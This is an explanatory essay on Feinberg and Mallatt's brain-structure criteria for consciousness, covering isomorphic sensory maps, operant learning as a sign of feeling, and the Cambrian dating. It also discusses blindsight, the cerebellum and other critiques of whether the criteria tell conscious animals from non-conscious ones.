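# Feinberg and Mallatt's brain-structure criteria for consciousness: Cambrian animals, nematodes and machines

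## The theory, the animals and the time scale

Neurobiological naturalism is a theory of how brains give rise to experience and which animals have it. Todd Feinberg, a neurologist and psychiatrist at Mount Sinai in New York, and the evolutionary biologist Jon Mallatt have developed it in papers and books since 2013. They hold that experience requires a living animal with a complex brain that builds detailed maps of the world from several senses and marks events as good or bad. They argue that such brains first appeared about 560 to 520 million years ago. Today vertebrates, arthropods (insects, spiders, crabs and their relatives) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) have them, but almost no other animals do.

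On this theory, a fruit fly has experiences and a nematode has none. Nematodes, or roundworms, are slender, unsegmented worms, most of them very small. Watching the two animals would not settle the matter, because both move towards food and away from harm. Both also have nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to stimuli that could damage tissue, and nematodes can learn and remember. Feinberg and Mallatt accept all of this but still distinguish the worm from the fly, because the two animals' brains are built so differently.

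### Primary consciousness

On this view, the fly has primary consciousness, which means having any experience at all, even without reflection or self-awareness. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that a creature has conscious experience when there is "something it is like" for the creature itself to be that creature. A bat presumably meets this condition, while a brick does not.

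In *Subjectivity "Demystified"*, Feinberg and Mallatt (2019) use a deliberately minimal definition of consciousness, borrowed from the consciousness researcher Antti Revonsuo, under which any pattern of experience counts, however faint, brief or meaningless. A fly that saw nothing but a blur would qualify, even if it did not know that it was seeing or that it was a fly. Feinberg and Mallatt call such knowledge "meta-awareness" in their 2016 book, as Villarreal (2024) notes in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and Neurobiological Naturalism*, and they do not require it for basic experience.

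Clever behaviour does not prove consciousness either. In their 2013 paper, Feinberg and Mallatt point out that computers have memory and that people can program them to learn, yet nobody supposes that the machines feel anything. They also distinguish nociception from pain. Nociception is the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, which can be entirely reflexive, while pain is an unpleasant experience. A nematode that recoils from a hot needle has nociception but, if the theory is right, never feels pain.

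Feinberg and Mallatt also use "sensory" or "phenomenal" consciousness for the same thing, and Feinberg now prefers "sentience". That word can mislead, because many writers use it only for pleasant or unpleasant feelings, while Feinberg also uses it for plain seeing and hearing.

### The authors' works

Feinberg first used the theory's name, "neurobiological naturalism", on his own in *Neuroontology, neurobiological naturalism, and consciousness* (2012). The name echoes the "biological naturalism" of the philosopher John Searle. Feinberg and Mallatt took from Searle the premise that consciousness is a biological phenomenon, caused by brain processes, that exists only from the point of view of the creature that has it. In *Consciousness*, Searle summarises his view as being that brain processes entirely cause consciousness and that it is realised in the brain's structures. He did not explain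 which structures these are, which animals have them or when they first appeared, and Feinberg and Mallatt added an account of all three.

Feinberg and Mallatt's first joint paper, *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* (2013), deals with vertebrates. It proposes layered sensory maps as the observable sign of experience and requires at least a forebrain, a midbrain and a hindbrain. If applied to every animal, this requirement would exclude the fruit fly, whose brain is organized differently.

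Feinberg and Mallatt cautiously extended their theory to invertebrates in *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* (2016). According to the book's summary, arthropods and cephalopods "meet many of the criteria", and consciousness arose in the first vertebrates and "possibly arthropods". Their *Consciousness Demystified* (2018) lists the neural features that they think only conscious brains have. The same year, in Scientific American's *Unlocking the Mystery of Consciousness*, they dropped the "possibly" for arthropods and wrote that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods are the only animals to pass both of their tests, one for mapped senses and one for learning from reward and punishment.

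Feinberg and Mallatt's *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (2020) then recast the theory in terms of emergence. An emergent property belongs to a whole system but not to any of its parts alone, as a cell is alive though none of its molecules are. Feinberg and Mallatt argue that consciousness emerges in this ordinary way from the interactions of neurons in a living body, and that it requires no new physics.

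Feinberg has since developed the theory alone, under the name neurobiological emergentism, in a book, *From Sensing to Sentience* (2024), and a paper, *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025). This later version adds velvet worms, soft-bodied relatives of the arthropods, to the conscious animals. It also leaves open whether experience began with the first cephalopods or only with the common ancestor of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

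### Where the animals stand in the family tree

Most animals are bilaterians, meaning that they have a left and a right side, at least early in life. Sponges and jellyfish fall outside the group. The animals that matter here sit on three branches within it:

- The moulting animals, which shed their outer covering as they grow, include both nematodes and arthropods. Velvet worms belong here too.
- The molluscs include clams, sea slugs and cephalopods. Earthworms and flatworms are more distant relatives on the same large branch.
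- The chordates have, at some stage of life, a stiff rod along the back with a nerve cord above it. They comprise amphioxus, the tunicates and the vertebrates.

Amphioxus is a fish-shaped animal 4 to 6 centimetres long that lives in burrows in the seabed. Tunicates, or sea squirts, swim as larvae and then become bag-like adults fixed to one spot. Molecular comparisons now put tunicates closer to the vertebrates than amphioxus, which zoologists long took to be the closest relative. Amphioxus is still the better guide to what the ancestor of all chordates looked like, because it has kept more of the old traits.

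According to the theory, each branch of this tree has both conscious and non-conscious members. A fruit fly is more closely related to a nematode than to any fish, and an octopus is more closely related to a clam than to a fly. Amphioxus, which has no experience under the theory, is more closely related to humans than any insect is. Feinberg and Mallatt conclude that consciousness arose at least three separate times. They cite evidence that the last common ancestor of vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods had no brain. Biologists disagree about that, and some think the ancestor had a simple brain, but the argument requires only that it lacked a complex one.

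Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. *Comparative animal consciousness* (Irwin, Chittka and colleagues, 2022), an editorial that Mallatt co-wrote, describes the view that all vertebrates, many arthropods and cephalopods are conscious as "growing but not unanimous". Some of the rival theories it lists restrict consciousness to mammals, birds and some reptiles, and others restrict it to humans. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka set a wider boundary, arguing before the 2013 paper that consciousness began with the first worm-like bilaterians and their ability to learn by association. Feinberg and Mallatt replied that worms and sea slugs can learn even though their nervous systems are too simple for experience.

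### Neurons and the parts of the brain

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals and passes them to other cells across junctions called synapses. The signals travel at roughly 0.5 to 100 metres per second, fast enough to coordinate a large body. In jellyfish, the neurons form a net throughout the body. In animals that move head first, many neurons are concentrated in a brain at the front, where the animal meets new stimuli.

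A vertebrate brain has three main divisions. The hindbrain joins the spinal cord and controls functions such as breathing and swallowing. The midbrain lies in front of it, and its roof is the optic tectum (called the superior colliculus in mammals), a layered structure where maps from the eyes, ears and skin lie one over another. The forebrain is at the front, and its upper part is the pallium. In mammals, the pallium includes the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the human brain. Feinberg and Mallatt locate most sensory experience in the tectum in fish and amphibians, and in the pallium in mammals, birds and reptiles.

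Amphioxus has counterparts of the hindbrain and the rear part of the forebrain, and perhaps a small midbrain. In 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt wrote that it has no counterpart of the telencephalon, the front part of the forebrain, which contains the pallium. By 2025 Feinberg accepted that it has some telencephalic structures, though far simpler ones than any vertebrate's. This makes the difference between amphioxus and the first fish more a matter of degree than it was in the original paper.

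Insects and octopuses don't have these divisions as such. Their brains have different parts in different places, so the comparison has to be based on what the parts do.

### Three levels

Feinberg and Mallatt describe consciousness as arising in three steps. In their independent comparison, *Consciousness and Complexity*, Ellia and Chis-Ciure (2022) stress that the theory treats the first two steps as necessary but not sufficient for experience. The dates have changed slightly between versions of the theory.

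| Level | Date given in 2020 | Date given in 2025 | Living examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | about 3.7 billion years ago | 3.5 to 3.4 billion years ago | bacteria, amoebae |
| Simple nervous systems | about 580 million years ago | about 570 million years ago | nematodes, sea slugs, amphioxus |
| Conscious brains | 560 to 520 million years ago | 560 to 520 million years ago | vertebrates, arthropods, cephalopods |

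The earlier figure for life fits the signs of bacteria, about 3.77 billion years old, that Villarreal cites from ancient seafloor deposits in Quebec. The argument does not depend on which figure is used.

Life comes first because a living thing has a boundary and keeps itself going, and Feinberg and Mallatt think a point of view has to start from there. Even single cells sense their surroundings. Feinberg's example of what he calls sensing without sentience is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims with five to ten whip-like flagella. When conditions are good, the flagella's motors turn anticlockwise and the cell runs forward. When conditions get worse, the motors reverse, the flagella splay apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. Over many runs and tumbles, the bacterium tends to end up somewhere better without choosing a direction.

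The second level brings neurons, reflexes and then what Feinberg and Mallatt call core brains. Feinberg links its start to a rise in oxygen, which made larger, active animals possible. A core brain combines signals from the senses, produces rhythmic movements such as crawling, and controls how alert the animal is. In 2020 Feinberg and Mallatt labelled this level "not conscious", reasoning that such animals only react. Feinberg's newer word is "presentient", and he places nematodes, amphioxus and sea slugs somewhere between sensing and sentience. This is hard to reconcile with the definition he and Mallatt started from. If the faintest experience counts as experience, an animal either has some or has none. Brains can evolve through a halfway stage, but it is not clear what it would mean for an animal to be halfway to having any experience.

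The third level adds image-forming eyes and other elaborate sense organs, many more neurons and types of neuron, and extensive two-way signaling between brain regions.

The 2013 paper dates this last step to between 560 and 520 million years ago. The later limit is the age of the oldest confirmed vertebrate fossils. If all living vertebrates have the required kind of brain, their common ancestor probably had it too, so consciousness is at least that old. The earlier limit is the age of the oldest bilaterian body fossils, 556 million years, rounded up to 560. Molecular clocks, which estimate the age of a lineage from the rate at which its genes change, put the origin of the vertebrate line earlier, at about 605 million years ago. Feinberg and Mallatt set that figure aside because critics have found that the method overestimates the age of animal groups.

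The 40-million-year window therefore reflects uncertainty about the fossils, and Feinberg and Mallatt sometimes narrow it to 540 to 520 million years ago. It also fits arthropods, whose oldest fossils with preserved brains are about 520 million years old. It fits cephalopods less well. Feinberg and Mallatt included them among the animals of the Cambrian in 2020, but in 2022 Irwin and colleagues, including Mallatt, dated cephalopod consciousness later than that of vertebrates and arthropods.

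### The Cambrian explosion and the first predators

The Cambrian is the geological period from about 541 to 488 million years ago, and the first with abundant fossils of complex animals. All of the thirty-odd major groups of bilaterians appeared between roughly 540 and 500 million years ago, in what palaeontologists call the Cambrian explosion.

Feinberg and Mallatt credit the Cambrian explosion largely to predation. On their account, earlier worms fed on the scum of the sea floor, and then some animals began to eat others. A hunter that could see its prey from a distance ate better, and prey that could see the hunter coming lived longer, so each improvement on one side raised the pressure on the other. Feinberg and Mallatt argue that this arms race favoured sharp vision and other distance senses, which map the space around the animal, as well as emotions to drive attack and escape. An animal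 with a mental map could find its way even without a scent or other stimulus to follow.

Many animals did not evolve complex brains. Such brains use a lot of energy, and there are ways to survive that take less. Feinberg and Mallatt give the example of the clam, which has hardly any brain, lives inside a shell and filters its food from the water.

Villarreal notes that researchers still debate how and why these traits evolved. Even if the predation explanation is right, it would account for good eyes, quick decisions and a memory for places just as well if none of these animals had felt anything. Fossils preserve eyes, limbs and sometimes the outline of a brain. Feinberg and Mallatt infer from these that the animals had an active way of life, like that of their living relatives. They then infer mapped senses from that way of life, and experience from the mapped senses. The first two inferences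 are ordinary palaeontology, but the third is an assumption about what sensory maps do. The date of 560 to 520 million years ago is a date for consciousness only if that assumption holds.

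## Layered sensory maps as a sign of experience

Feinberg and Mallatt call these sensory maps isomorphic, a term they take from comparative anatomy. In an isomorphic map, neighbouring points on a sense organ send signals to neighbouring points in the brain. Most human senses have several such maps, one after another along the route from the sense organ to the cortex. Feinberg and Mallatt claim that if an animal has detailed maps from several senses, and these maps meet somewhere in its brain, the animal experiences the scene they represent.

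### What counts as a map

An isomorphic map has to keep points in order, but it can stretch or shrink the distances between them. Take a strip of skin 10 millimetres long whose receptors send signals to a strip of brain 12 millimetres long. Suppose that the sensitive middle of the skin, from 4 to 6 millimetres, gets 4 millimetres of brain for every millimetre of skin, and that the rest gets only half a millimetre. A touch at position x on the skin then reaches position f(x) in the brain, where:

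- f(x) = x/2 for x from 0 to 4
- f(x) = 4x − 14 for x from 4 to 6
- f(x) = x/2 + 7 for x from 6 to 10

Touches at 3, 5 and 9 millimetres along the skin reach the brain at 1.5, 6 and 11.5 millimetres along its surface. The middle fifth of the skin takes up two thirds of the space in the brain, but this is still a map because the points stay in the same order.

The touch map in the human cortex is distorted in this way. The lips and fingertips, which are full of nerve endings, take up far more of it than the back. Real maps also have breaks. If signals from the first half of the skin strip went to one part of the brain and signals from the second half went to another, touches at 4.9 and 5.1 millimetres would arrive far apart, and the neighbour rule would hold only within each half. Human vision has such a break down the middle, because each side of the brain receives the opposite half of the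 visual field.

A scrambled strip, with the same connections ending in random places, would carry just as much information, because anyone with a list of the connections could still work out where each touch fell. The orderly layout shortens the wiring between cells that deal with neighbouring points, which helps because much sensory processing compares neighbours. In lateral inhibition, for example, an active cell damps the cells beside it, which sharpens edges in vision and touch and separates close pitches in hearing. Shorter wiring would save a brain energy, but that doesn't readily explain why an orderly layout would make the difference between having an experience and having none.

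### Four kinds of map, and the trouble with smell

Neuroscientists name maps after what they preserve:

- Retinotopic maps follow the layout of the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye.
- Somatotopic maps follow the layout of the body.
- Tonotopic maps follow pitch. The inner ear sorts sounds by frequency along its length, so neighbouring receptors respond to neighbouring pitches.
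- Chemotopic maps, for smell and taste, sort signals by the chemicals that cause them.

Smell fits the definition badly. The smell of ammonia does not lie between two other smells the way the wrist lies between the hand and the elbow. In the olfactory bulb, the first stage of smell processing in the brain, each odour activates its own set of small clusters called glomeruli, and Feinberg and Mallatt compare the resulting pattern to a bar code. In 2013 they accepted that smell and taste maps are spatial at only some stages, but they still called them "isomorphic". Without the rule that neighbours map to neighbours, the definition requires only that different odours reliably produce different patterns, which is true of almost any animal that can tell two odours apart.

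Feinberg and Mallatt can hardly exclude smell, since people obviously experience it. But people experience smell vividly even though its maps are the least map-like of any sense's.

### From the eye to the image

Feinberg and Mallatt require multiple maps arranged in a neural hierarchy, a series of stations in which each map feeds the next and later maps combine more information. The table simplifies the routes they listed in 2013.

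| Sense | First station | Second station | Third station in mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | ganglion cells of the retina | thalamus; optic tectum | primary visual cortex |
| Touch | touch nuclei in the brainstem | thalamus; optic tectum | primary somatosensory cortex |
| Pain | upper layer of the spinal cord's rear part; a brainstem nucleus for the face | thalamus; optic tectum | somatosensory cortex, insula and anterior cingulate |
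| Hearing | cochlear nuclei | thalamus; inferior colliculus; optic tectum | primary auditory cortex |
| Balance | vestibular nuclei | thalamus; optic tectum | vestibular cortex |
| Smell | olfactory bulb | olfactory cortex | orbitofrontal cortex; hippocampus |

The thalamus is a group of relay centres deep in the forebrain. Smell is the only sense in the table whose signals can reach the upper forebrain without passing through the thalamus. Feinberg and Mallatt conclude that a thalamic relay is not essential for experience.

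When a shrimp drifts across a trout's view, light from it falls on the rods and cones of the retina, which pass signals to bipolar cells and then to ganglion cells. Each ganglion cell responds to light in one small patch of the retina, so no single cell in the retina registers the shrimp's shape. The ganglion cells' long fibres form the optic nerve, and most of them run to the optic tectum, where they end in the same spatial order in which they left the eye. Tectal cells then combine the signals. In amphibians, whose tectum does a similar job, researchers have found separate subsystems for size and shape, for speed and pattern of movement, and for changes in the light. The tectum's output turns the eyes, head or body towards the target. Feinberg and Mallatt hold that the tectum is where the trout sees the shrimp.

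In a mammal the signal takes the same course through the retina. Most of the fibres then go to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual part of the thalamus, which relays the signal to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. V1 holds a retinotopic map, and so do many areas beyond it. *Retinotopic Maps, Spatial Tuning, and Locations of Human Visual Areas* lists more than a dozen in the human cortex. Researchers find them by moving a pattern across a person's visual field during a brain scan and noting which part of the cortex responds at each moment. In the higher areas each cell responds to a larger part of the scene. Beyond the single-sense maps, vision, touch and hearing come together in association areas, which Feinberg and Mallatt count as a fourth station.

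Feinberg and Mallatt call the result a sensory mental image. They mean the experience that comes directly from processing current sensory input, rather than a picture someone imagines with their eyes closed. These images can be heard, felt or smelled as well as seen. In mammals, they say, images emerge only at the third station and above, while in fish and amphibians the second station is enough, so the number of stations does not show where experience begins. For example, they count the tectum as a seat of experience in a trout, but not its human counterpart, the superior colliculus.

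### How the maps work together

The stacked maps in the tectum are in register, which means that cells responding to the same direction in space sit close together. A splash on the left therefore excites the same part of the tectum whether the animal sees it, hears it or feels the ripple. Hearing takes an extra step because the ear sorts sounds by pitch rather than direction, so the brain has to work out a sound's direction before a map of sounds can line up with the visual map.

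Whenever a signal reaches a higher station in the hierarchy, that station also sends signals back to the lower one, an exchange that neuroscientists call recurrent or re-entrant processing. The lower station's response can then depend on what the higher one has already combined. Signals that keep circulating also preserve information briefly after the stimulus has gone.

The reticular formation, a network of neurons running through the brainstem, sends signals widely through the brain that set its overall level of activity and keep the animal alert. Vertebrates need it for attention and consciousness, but it adds no detail to the sensory scene. In 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt required a mapped hierarchy connected to an arousal system, so even then a brain with maps alone would have failed their test.

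### The inference from maps to experience

By 2020 Feinberg and Mallatt had put the claim as a conditional. If an animal has pathways that carry mapped, point-by-point signals from different senses, and if these maps converge in its brain, then the animal consciously experiences a unified image of its surroundings. Written out with the reasoning behind it, the argument has three steps:

1. The animal's brain builds detailed maps from several senses, and the maps converge.
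2. Such maps cost energy to build and run, so the animal must use them, for example to guide its movements.
3. Therefore the animal experiences a unified image.

Anatomists can check the first step by tracing nerve fibres and recording from cells. The second is ordinary evolutionary reasoning. In *Debunking a myth*, a critique of the idea that plants are conscious, Mallatt and his co-authors write that an animal that spends energy on such maps will use them as "mental reference images" for moving about. But calling the images "mental" presupposes that the animal experiences them. A map can steer a movement without anyone experiencing it, so the third step follows from the first two only if one adds that any brain using converging maps in this way experiences them. Feinberg and Mallatt acknowledge that this is an assumption.

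People who lose V1 also lose visual experience and most of the abilities that go with it. In 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt wrote that the simplest explanation is that the cortex's mapped areas are necessary for sensory consciousness. Even if they are right, this is evidence that human vision needs a mapped area. It does not show that having mapped areas is enough for experience, which they would need to show to infer from such areas that a fish or a fly is conscious.

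Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, dispute the third step. They argue that nothing about having sensory maps makes experience necessary, and they give two examples of places where they think maps converge without feeling, the spinal cord of mammals and the tectum of fish. The fish example assumes what is in dispute, since Feinberg and Mallatt think a fish's experience arises in the tectum. The spinal cord is a better example, because *Debunking a myth* also treats it as non-conscious. But its maps come from different kinds of bodily sensation, such as touch and temperature, and Feinberg and Mallatt could answer that they require maps from separate senses, such as vision and hearing.

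Key and colleagues also question whether V1 is strictly necessary. Electrical stimulation of higher visual areas has made some people with V1 damage see flashes of light. A flash is far less than normal sight, but it counts as consciousness under Feinberg and Mallatt's minimal definition.

### The cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain below the cortex, smooths and coordinates movement. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who explains consciousness in terms of how much information a system integrates, uses it as a test case in *An information integration theory of consciousness*. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, huge numbers of synapses, and mapped inputs from the environment, yet damaging or removing it has very little effect on what a person experiences.

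Recent brain scans show more maps in the cerebellum. Zuiderbaan, van der Zwaag and Knapen (2025), in *Task-Dependent Visual Topographic Connectivity in the Human Cerebellum*, analysed high-resolution scans of 174 people who had each spent about an hour watching film clips and another hour resting with their eyes open. For each small volume of the cerebellum, the researchers searched for the patch of V1 whose activity best predicted that volume's activity. Because V1 is a map of the visual field, the matching patch shows which part of the field the volume follows. To rule out general effects such as arousal, they subtracted what the average activity of V1 could predict.

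The three regions where earlier work had found visual maps followed V1's layout more closely during the films than at rest. In one of them, which helps to control eye movements, the map also extended much further from the centre of gaze than before. A fourth region, in a part of the cerebellum that nobody had considered visual, showed a map only during the films. The effects are small, since the threshold for plotting an area was only 2.5 per cent of extra variance explained. The method also measures activity that the cerebellum shares with V1, not its own response to light. Still, the maps cover the part of the brain that adjusts eye movements, and on the usual view nobody experiences them. Zuiderbaan and colleagues did not look for aligned maps of sight, sound and touch like those in the tectum, so the cerebellum matches the first step of the argument only in part.

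The evidence that the cerebellum is non-conscious is good but not clear-cut. Researchers often cite people born without a cerebellum, but according to *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, most of these people have some remnants of one, and the data on their behaviour are few and inconsistent. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* reports that patterns of cerebellar activity vary somewhat with a person's level of consciousness. This could be only because the cerebellum exchanges signals with the cortex, whose activity is changing.

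Feinberg and Mallatt wrote in 2020 that some complex brain regions, such as the cerebellum, work without consciousness because they lack extensive cross-communication.

Feinberg and Mallatt's explanation depends on what they mean by "cross-communication." *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of Tononi's theory, quotes him as saying that the cerebellum is heavily connected to the cortex but lacks sideways connections among its own modules. Distant patches of it therefore work almost independently. Feinberg and Mallatt's explanation fits this anatomy if they mean sideways connections, but it fails if they mean any two-way traffic between brain regions, because the cerebellum has plenty of that. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* similarly argues that the cortex has so many links with nearly every other region that Tononi's theory cannot explain why the cerebellum is non-conscious.

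### Blindsight

People with damage to V1 on one side are blind in the opposite half of their visual field. Some of them can still guess well above chance whether something is there, or what it is, even though they say they cannot see it. This ability is called blindsight. *A little history goes a long way* describes how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz gave patients "commentary keys", which they pressed after each forced guess to report whether they had actually seen anything.

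Patients can also move their eyes towards a light in the blind field. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* describes an experiment in which they did so even though they were no better than chance when they said whether a light was there. Their eye movements started later and fell shorter than those of healthy people. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* reports that monkeys with the same damage can also locate a target when they have to choose a place, but behave as if they had not noticed it when the task is to report whether there was a target at all.

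Much of this ability seems to depend on the superior colliculus. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* describes studies that found residual vision in patients with V1 damage but not in patients with damage to the colliculus. *Implicit Selective Attention* reports that in monkeys that have lost V1, removing the colliculus impairs the remaining vision, as does temporarily blocking its connection to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus.

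The human colliculus also has an orderly map of the visual field. The scans in *Spatially Specific Working Memory Activity in the Human Superior Colliculus* show that the upper-to-lower field runs from the inner to the outer side, and the centre-to-edge direction runs from front to back. The colliculus receives input from other senses and guides eye movements, but it appears to do all this without producing any experience that the patient can report.

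Guo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Human subcortical pathways automatically detect collision trajectory without attention and awareness*, tested this with an approaching ball that would either hit the viewer's head or narrowly miss. They first scanned 20 healthy people under two conditions. In one, participants judged whether the ball would hit them. In the other, they ignored the ball and watched for colour changes at the centre of the screen, detecting about 96 per cent of them. The colliculus responded more strongly to hits than to near misses when participants ignored the ball (p = 0.029), but the difference was not significant when they attended to it.

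The researchers then scanned patients who were blind in half of the visual field because the pathway from the thalamus to V1 was damaged on one side. The colliculus on the damaged side responded to balls on a collision course in the blind half. Stronger responses correlated with better detection of the collisions, even when the patients were not aware of the balls.

In 2013, Feinberg and Mallatt addressed blindsight, arguing mainly that it is too limited to be a model for how a fish sees. Unconscious vision in humans is brief and inflexible, and people can make little use of it in planning. They wrote that a fish or frog with only this kind of vision would be "fast prey". They added that unconscious processing in humans is so closely tied to the conscious cortex that it is weak evidence about animals whose consciousness, if they have any, is located elsewhere in the brain.

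This argument has some merit. The human colliculus is a weaker visual organ than a fish's tectum. Early mammals were nocturnal and relied on smell, and their descendants do more of their visual processing in the cortex. A colliculus working without V1 would probably do badly, whether or not a fish's tectum is conscious. But for the same reason, the weakness of blindsight is poor evidence that good vision needs consciousness. Blindsight may be weak because the human colliculus is weak, and a large, fully working tectum might support very good vision without any experience.

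Feinberg and Mallatt concede that fish, amphibians and reptiles might have elaborate unconscious processes unlike any found in human experiments. They write that their hypothesis would rule this out only if its central assumption is true.

A patient who says "I saw nothing" relies on the cortex to speak, so if the colliculus produced some faint experience that never reached the speech areas, it would go unreported. Feinberg and Mallatt do not make this argument. They locate mammalian experience in the cortex and reject the neuroscientist Björn Merker's view that it is centred in the brainstem. Their position implies that the colliculus no longer supports experience in humans, though the same structure does in fish, even though the human colliculus still holds a map and guides behaviour.

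### Body senses that nobody feels

Several senses inside the body have nerve pathways much like those of touch and vision, but people feel little or nothing from them. Feinberg and Mallatt themselves list several examples. The brain receives signals about tendon stretch and about blood pressure in the carotid arteries of the neck, but people experience neither. Vestibular reflexes adjust the body's balance without awareness. Much of proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving, is also unconscious. This example is the hardest to reconcile with their criteria because proprioceptive pathways are isomorphic.

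Feinberg and Mallatt reply that they never said all mapped hierarchies are conscious. The lower levels of a hierarchy can affect behaviour without experience, and some whole systems operate outside awareness. They suggest that consciousness mainly involves the senses most vital for survival. They also cite Merker's suggestion that a constant stream of information about the body's own movements would disturb the stable picture of the world that an animal needs to choose its actions.

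Importance for survival does not reliably distinguish conscious senses from unconscious ones. A sudden fall in blood pressure can kill faster than most things a person might see, and people who lose proprioception struggle even to walk. Feinberg and Mallatt say, more plausibly, that conscious maps help an animal decide how to respond to complex and changing surroundings. An animal that sees a predator has to choose what to do, whereas a fall in blood pressure needs only a standard correction. This explains why it would be useful for vision to be conscious and for proprioception not to be, but it doesn't explain what happens in the visual pathway that doesn't happen in the proprioceptive one. A criterion for judging unfamiliar brains has to identify that difference.

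### What the replies do to the criterion

Each of these replies depends on something other than the maps. The cerebellum has maps but is excluded because it lacks cross-communication, and the lower stations of a hierarchy have maps but are excluded because of their position. Feinberg and Mallatt answered the objection that computers can also map stimuli by saying that brains have a special kind of map, with two-way communication between levels. In the same paper, they suggest that recurrent signalling "could be a hallmark of consciousness". Two-way connections were therefore part of the theory from the start, but by 2020 they were used to separate conscious maps from unconscious ones.

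People experience smells even though the brain's maps for smell have little order, and the more orderly visual maps in the cerebellum produce no experience. If both observations are right, an orderly layout is neither necessary nor sufficient for experience, and something about how the processing stations interact must make the difference.

Two-way connections may not be able to do this job either. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* describes brain scans of people who had lost a whole cerebral hemisphere to surgery. The scans showed fibre connections between the colliculus and areas of the cortex only in patients with blindsight, or unconscious vision, and these patients still reported seeing nothing. Scans of this type cannot show which way signals travel, so the connections might run mostly in one direction, and they might also be too few to produce conscious vision. But Feinberg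 and Mallatt don't specify how much two-way signalling is enough, which makes it hard to say in advance which brain regions should be conscious.

The shift also changes what researchers need to find in other animals. Maps are fairly easy to demonstrate, and by 2013 the evidence for them in the fish tectum was strong. Recurrent signalling is harder to demonstrate because researchers have to use electrodes or imaging to track activity in both directions in a living brain. In 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt were still asking for such recordings between the thalamus and tectum of fish and amphibians. Anatomists had found connections running both ways, but those connections alone do not show that the two regions exchange signals as a mammal's cortex and thalamus do.

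In their defence, Feinberg and Mallatt call the maps a marker for consciousness, and their premise is about whole animals. The cerebellum, the colliculus of a blindsight patient and the pathways for proprioception are all parts of a conscious person's brain, so strictly speaking they do not refute the premise. Refuting it would take an animal with converging maps and no experience, which would be difficult to find because no one can independently check that an animal has no experience. But if maps can operate in parts of the human brain without anyone experiencing them, finding maps in an animal is a reason to look for the other features and is not enough to settle whether the animal is conscious.

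## How the list of brain features was derived

Feinberg and Mallatt found the other features by comparing animals. Most researchers who look for the neural correlates of consciousness, meaning the brain processes that reliably accompany experience, study the cortex of humans and other mammals. Their results are of little use for judging animals without a cortex, such as crabs. Feinberg and Mallatt instead started from two premises about which animals have experience and looked for what the brains of those animals have in common.

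Mallatt (2021), in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, presents the method as a flow chart. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Adopt two premises. An animal whose brain combines detailed maps from several senses experiences a unified image, and an animal capable of complex operant learning has good and bad feelings.
2. Search all living things for the groups that satisfy both premises.
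3. List the further traits that these groups share and simpler animals lack. Feinberg and Mallatt call these the special neurobiological features of consciousness.
4. Test whether the features cause experience.

The search in step 2 identified the vertebrates, the arthropods and the cephalopods. Step 4 has not been done yet, but Mallatt adopts a procedure from Searle for it: test whether producing the features makes an unconscious subject conscious and whether shutting them down removes consciousness, then work out why.

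### Learning as a sign of feeling

The map premise covers only image-based consciousness, the experience of the world or the body as a mapped scene. A map can show where a wasp is without making the wasp unpleasant. Affective consciousness is experience that feels good or bad, such as pain, pleasure or fear. Feinberg and Mallatt look for it separately because they think it depends on different brain regions. In mammals, they place mapped images mainly in the cortex and feelings mainly below it, in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the deeper parts of the cerebrum. As evidence, they cite the strong emotional behaviour of children born with little or no cortex and of mammals whose cortex was removed in experiments. Some researchers reject this division and place all mammalian experience in the cortex.

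Feinberg and Mallatt chose the more complex kinds of operant learning as their sign of affective consciousness. In operant learning, an animal changes its behaviour because of the consequences. In classical conditioning, an animal links a new stimulus to one that already triggers a response, as when Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a bell. Feinberg and Mallatt exclude all classical conditioning and the simpler kinds of operant learning, because a spinal cord can do both without a brain.

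*Debunking a myth* describes the experiments. In one, researchers cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper chest and began training the next day. They gave the leg a mild shock just before giving the tail a shock that dulls the response to painful heat. After training, the leg shock alone made the rat slower to flick its tail away from a hot beam, which showed that the cord below the cut had learned to associate the two shocks.

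The operant experiment used a rod attached to the rat's foot, above a dish of salt solution. Whenever the leg drifted down, the rod touched the liquid and completed a circuit, and the shock made the leg jerk up. As the cycle repeated, the leg took longer to drift down and the shocks came less often, which showed that the cord had learned from punishment. On the dominant view, an isolated spinal cord feels nothing, so this kind of learning cannot be a sign of feeling.

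The cord could change only one movement of one leg. Feinberg and Mallatt therefore require an animal to learn a brand-new behaviour that uses its whole body. Their standard example is a rat in a box that presses a lever by accident and gets food. After a few trials, the rat walks to the lever and presses it. Rats have no inborn lever-pressing routine, and they must coordinate their eyes, legs and paws to do it.

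They call the rat's behaviour "double" evidence of feeling, because the rat is first attracted to the food and later recalls it as a reason to act. Feinberg and Mallatt put the reasoning more strongly in 2019, writing that if an animal reacts to a reward and then shows through complex behaviour that it remembers the reward, it must have felt the reward.

The word "must" is too strong. Feinberg and Mallatt themselves say that bacteria move towards food without feeling anything and that a spinal cord can store the effects of past punishment, so each half of the double evidence occurs without feeling. The two halves together could still be better evidence than either alone, especially in an animal that behaves flexibly. But remembering that a lever produced food is not the same as having enjoyed the food. The premise rests on the human case, where learning from reward and punishment usually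 comes with positive and negative emotions.

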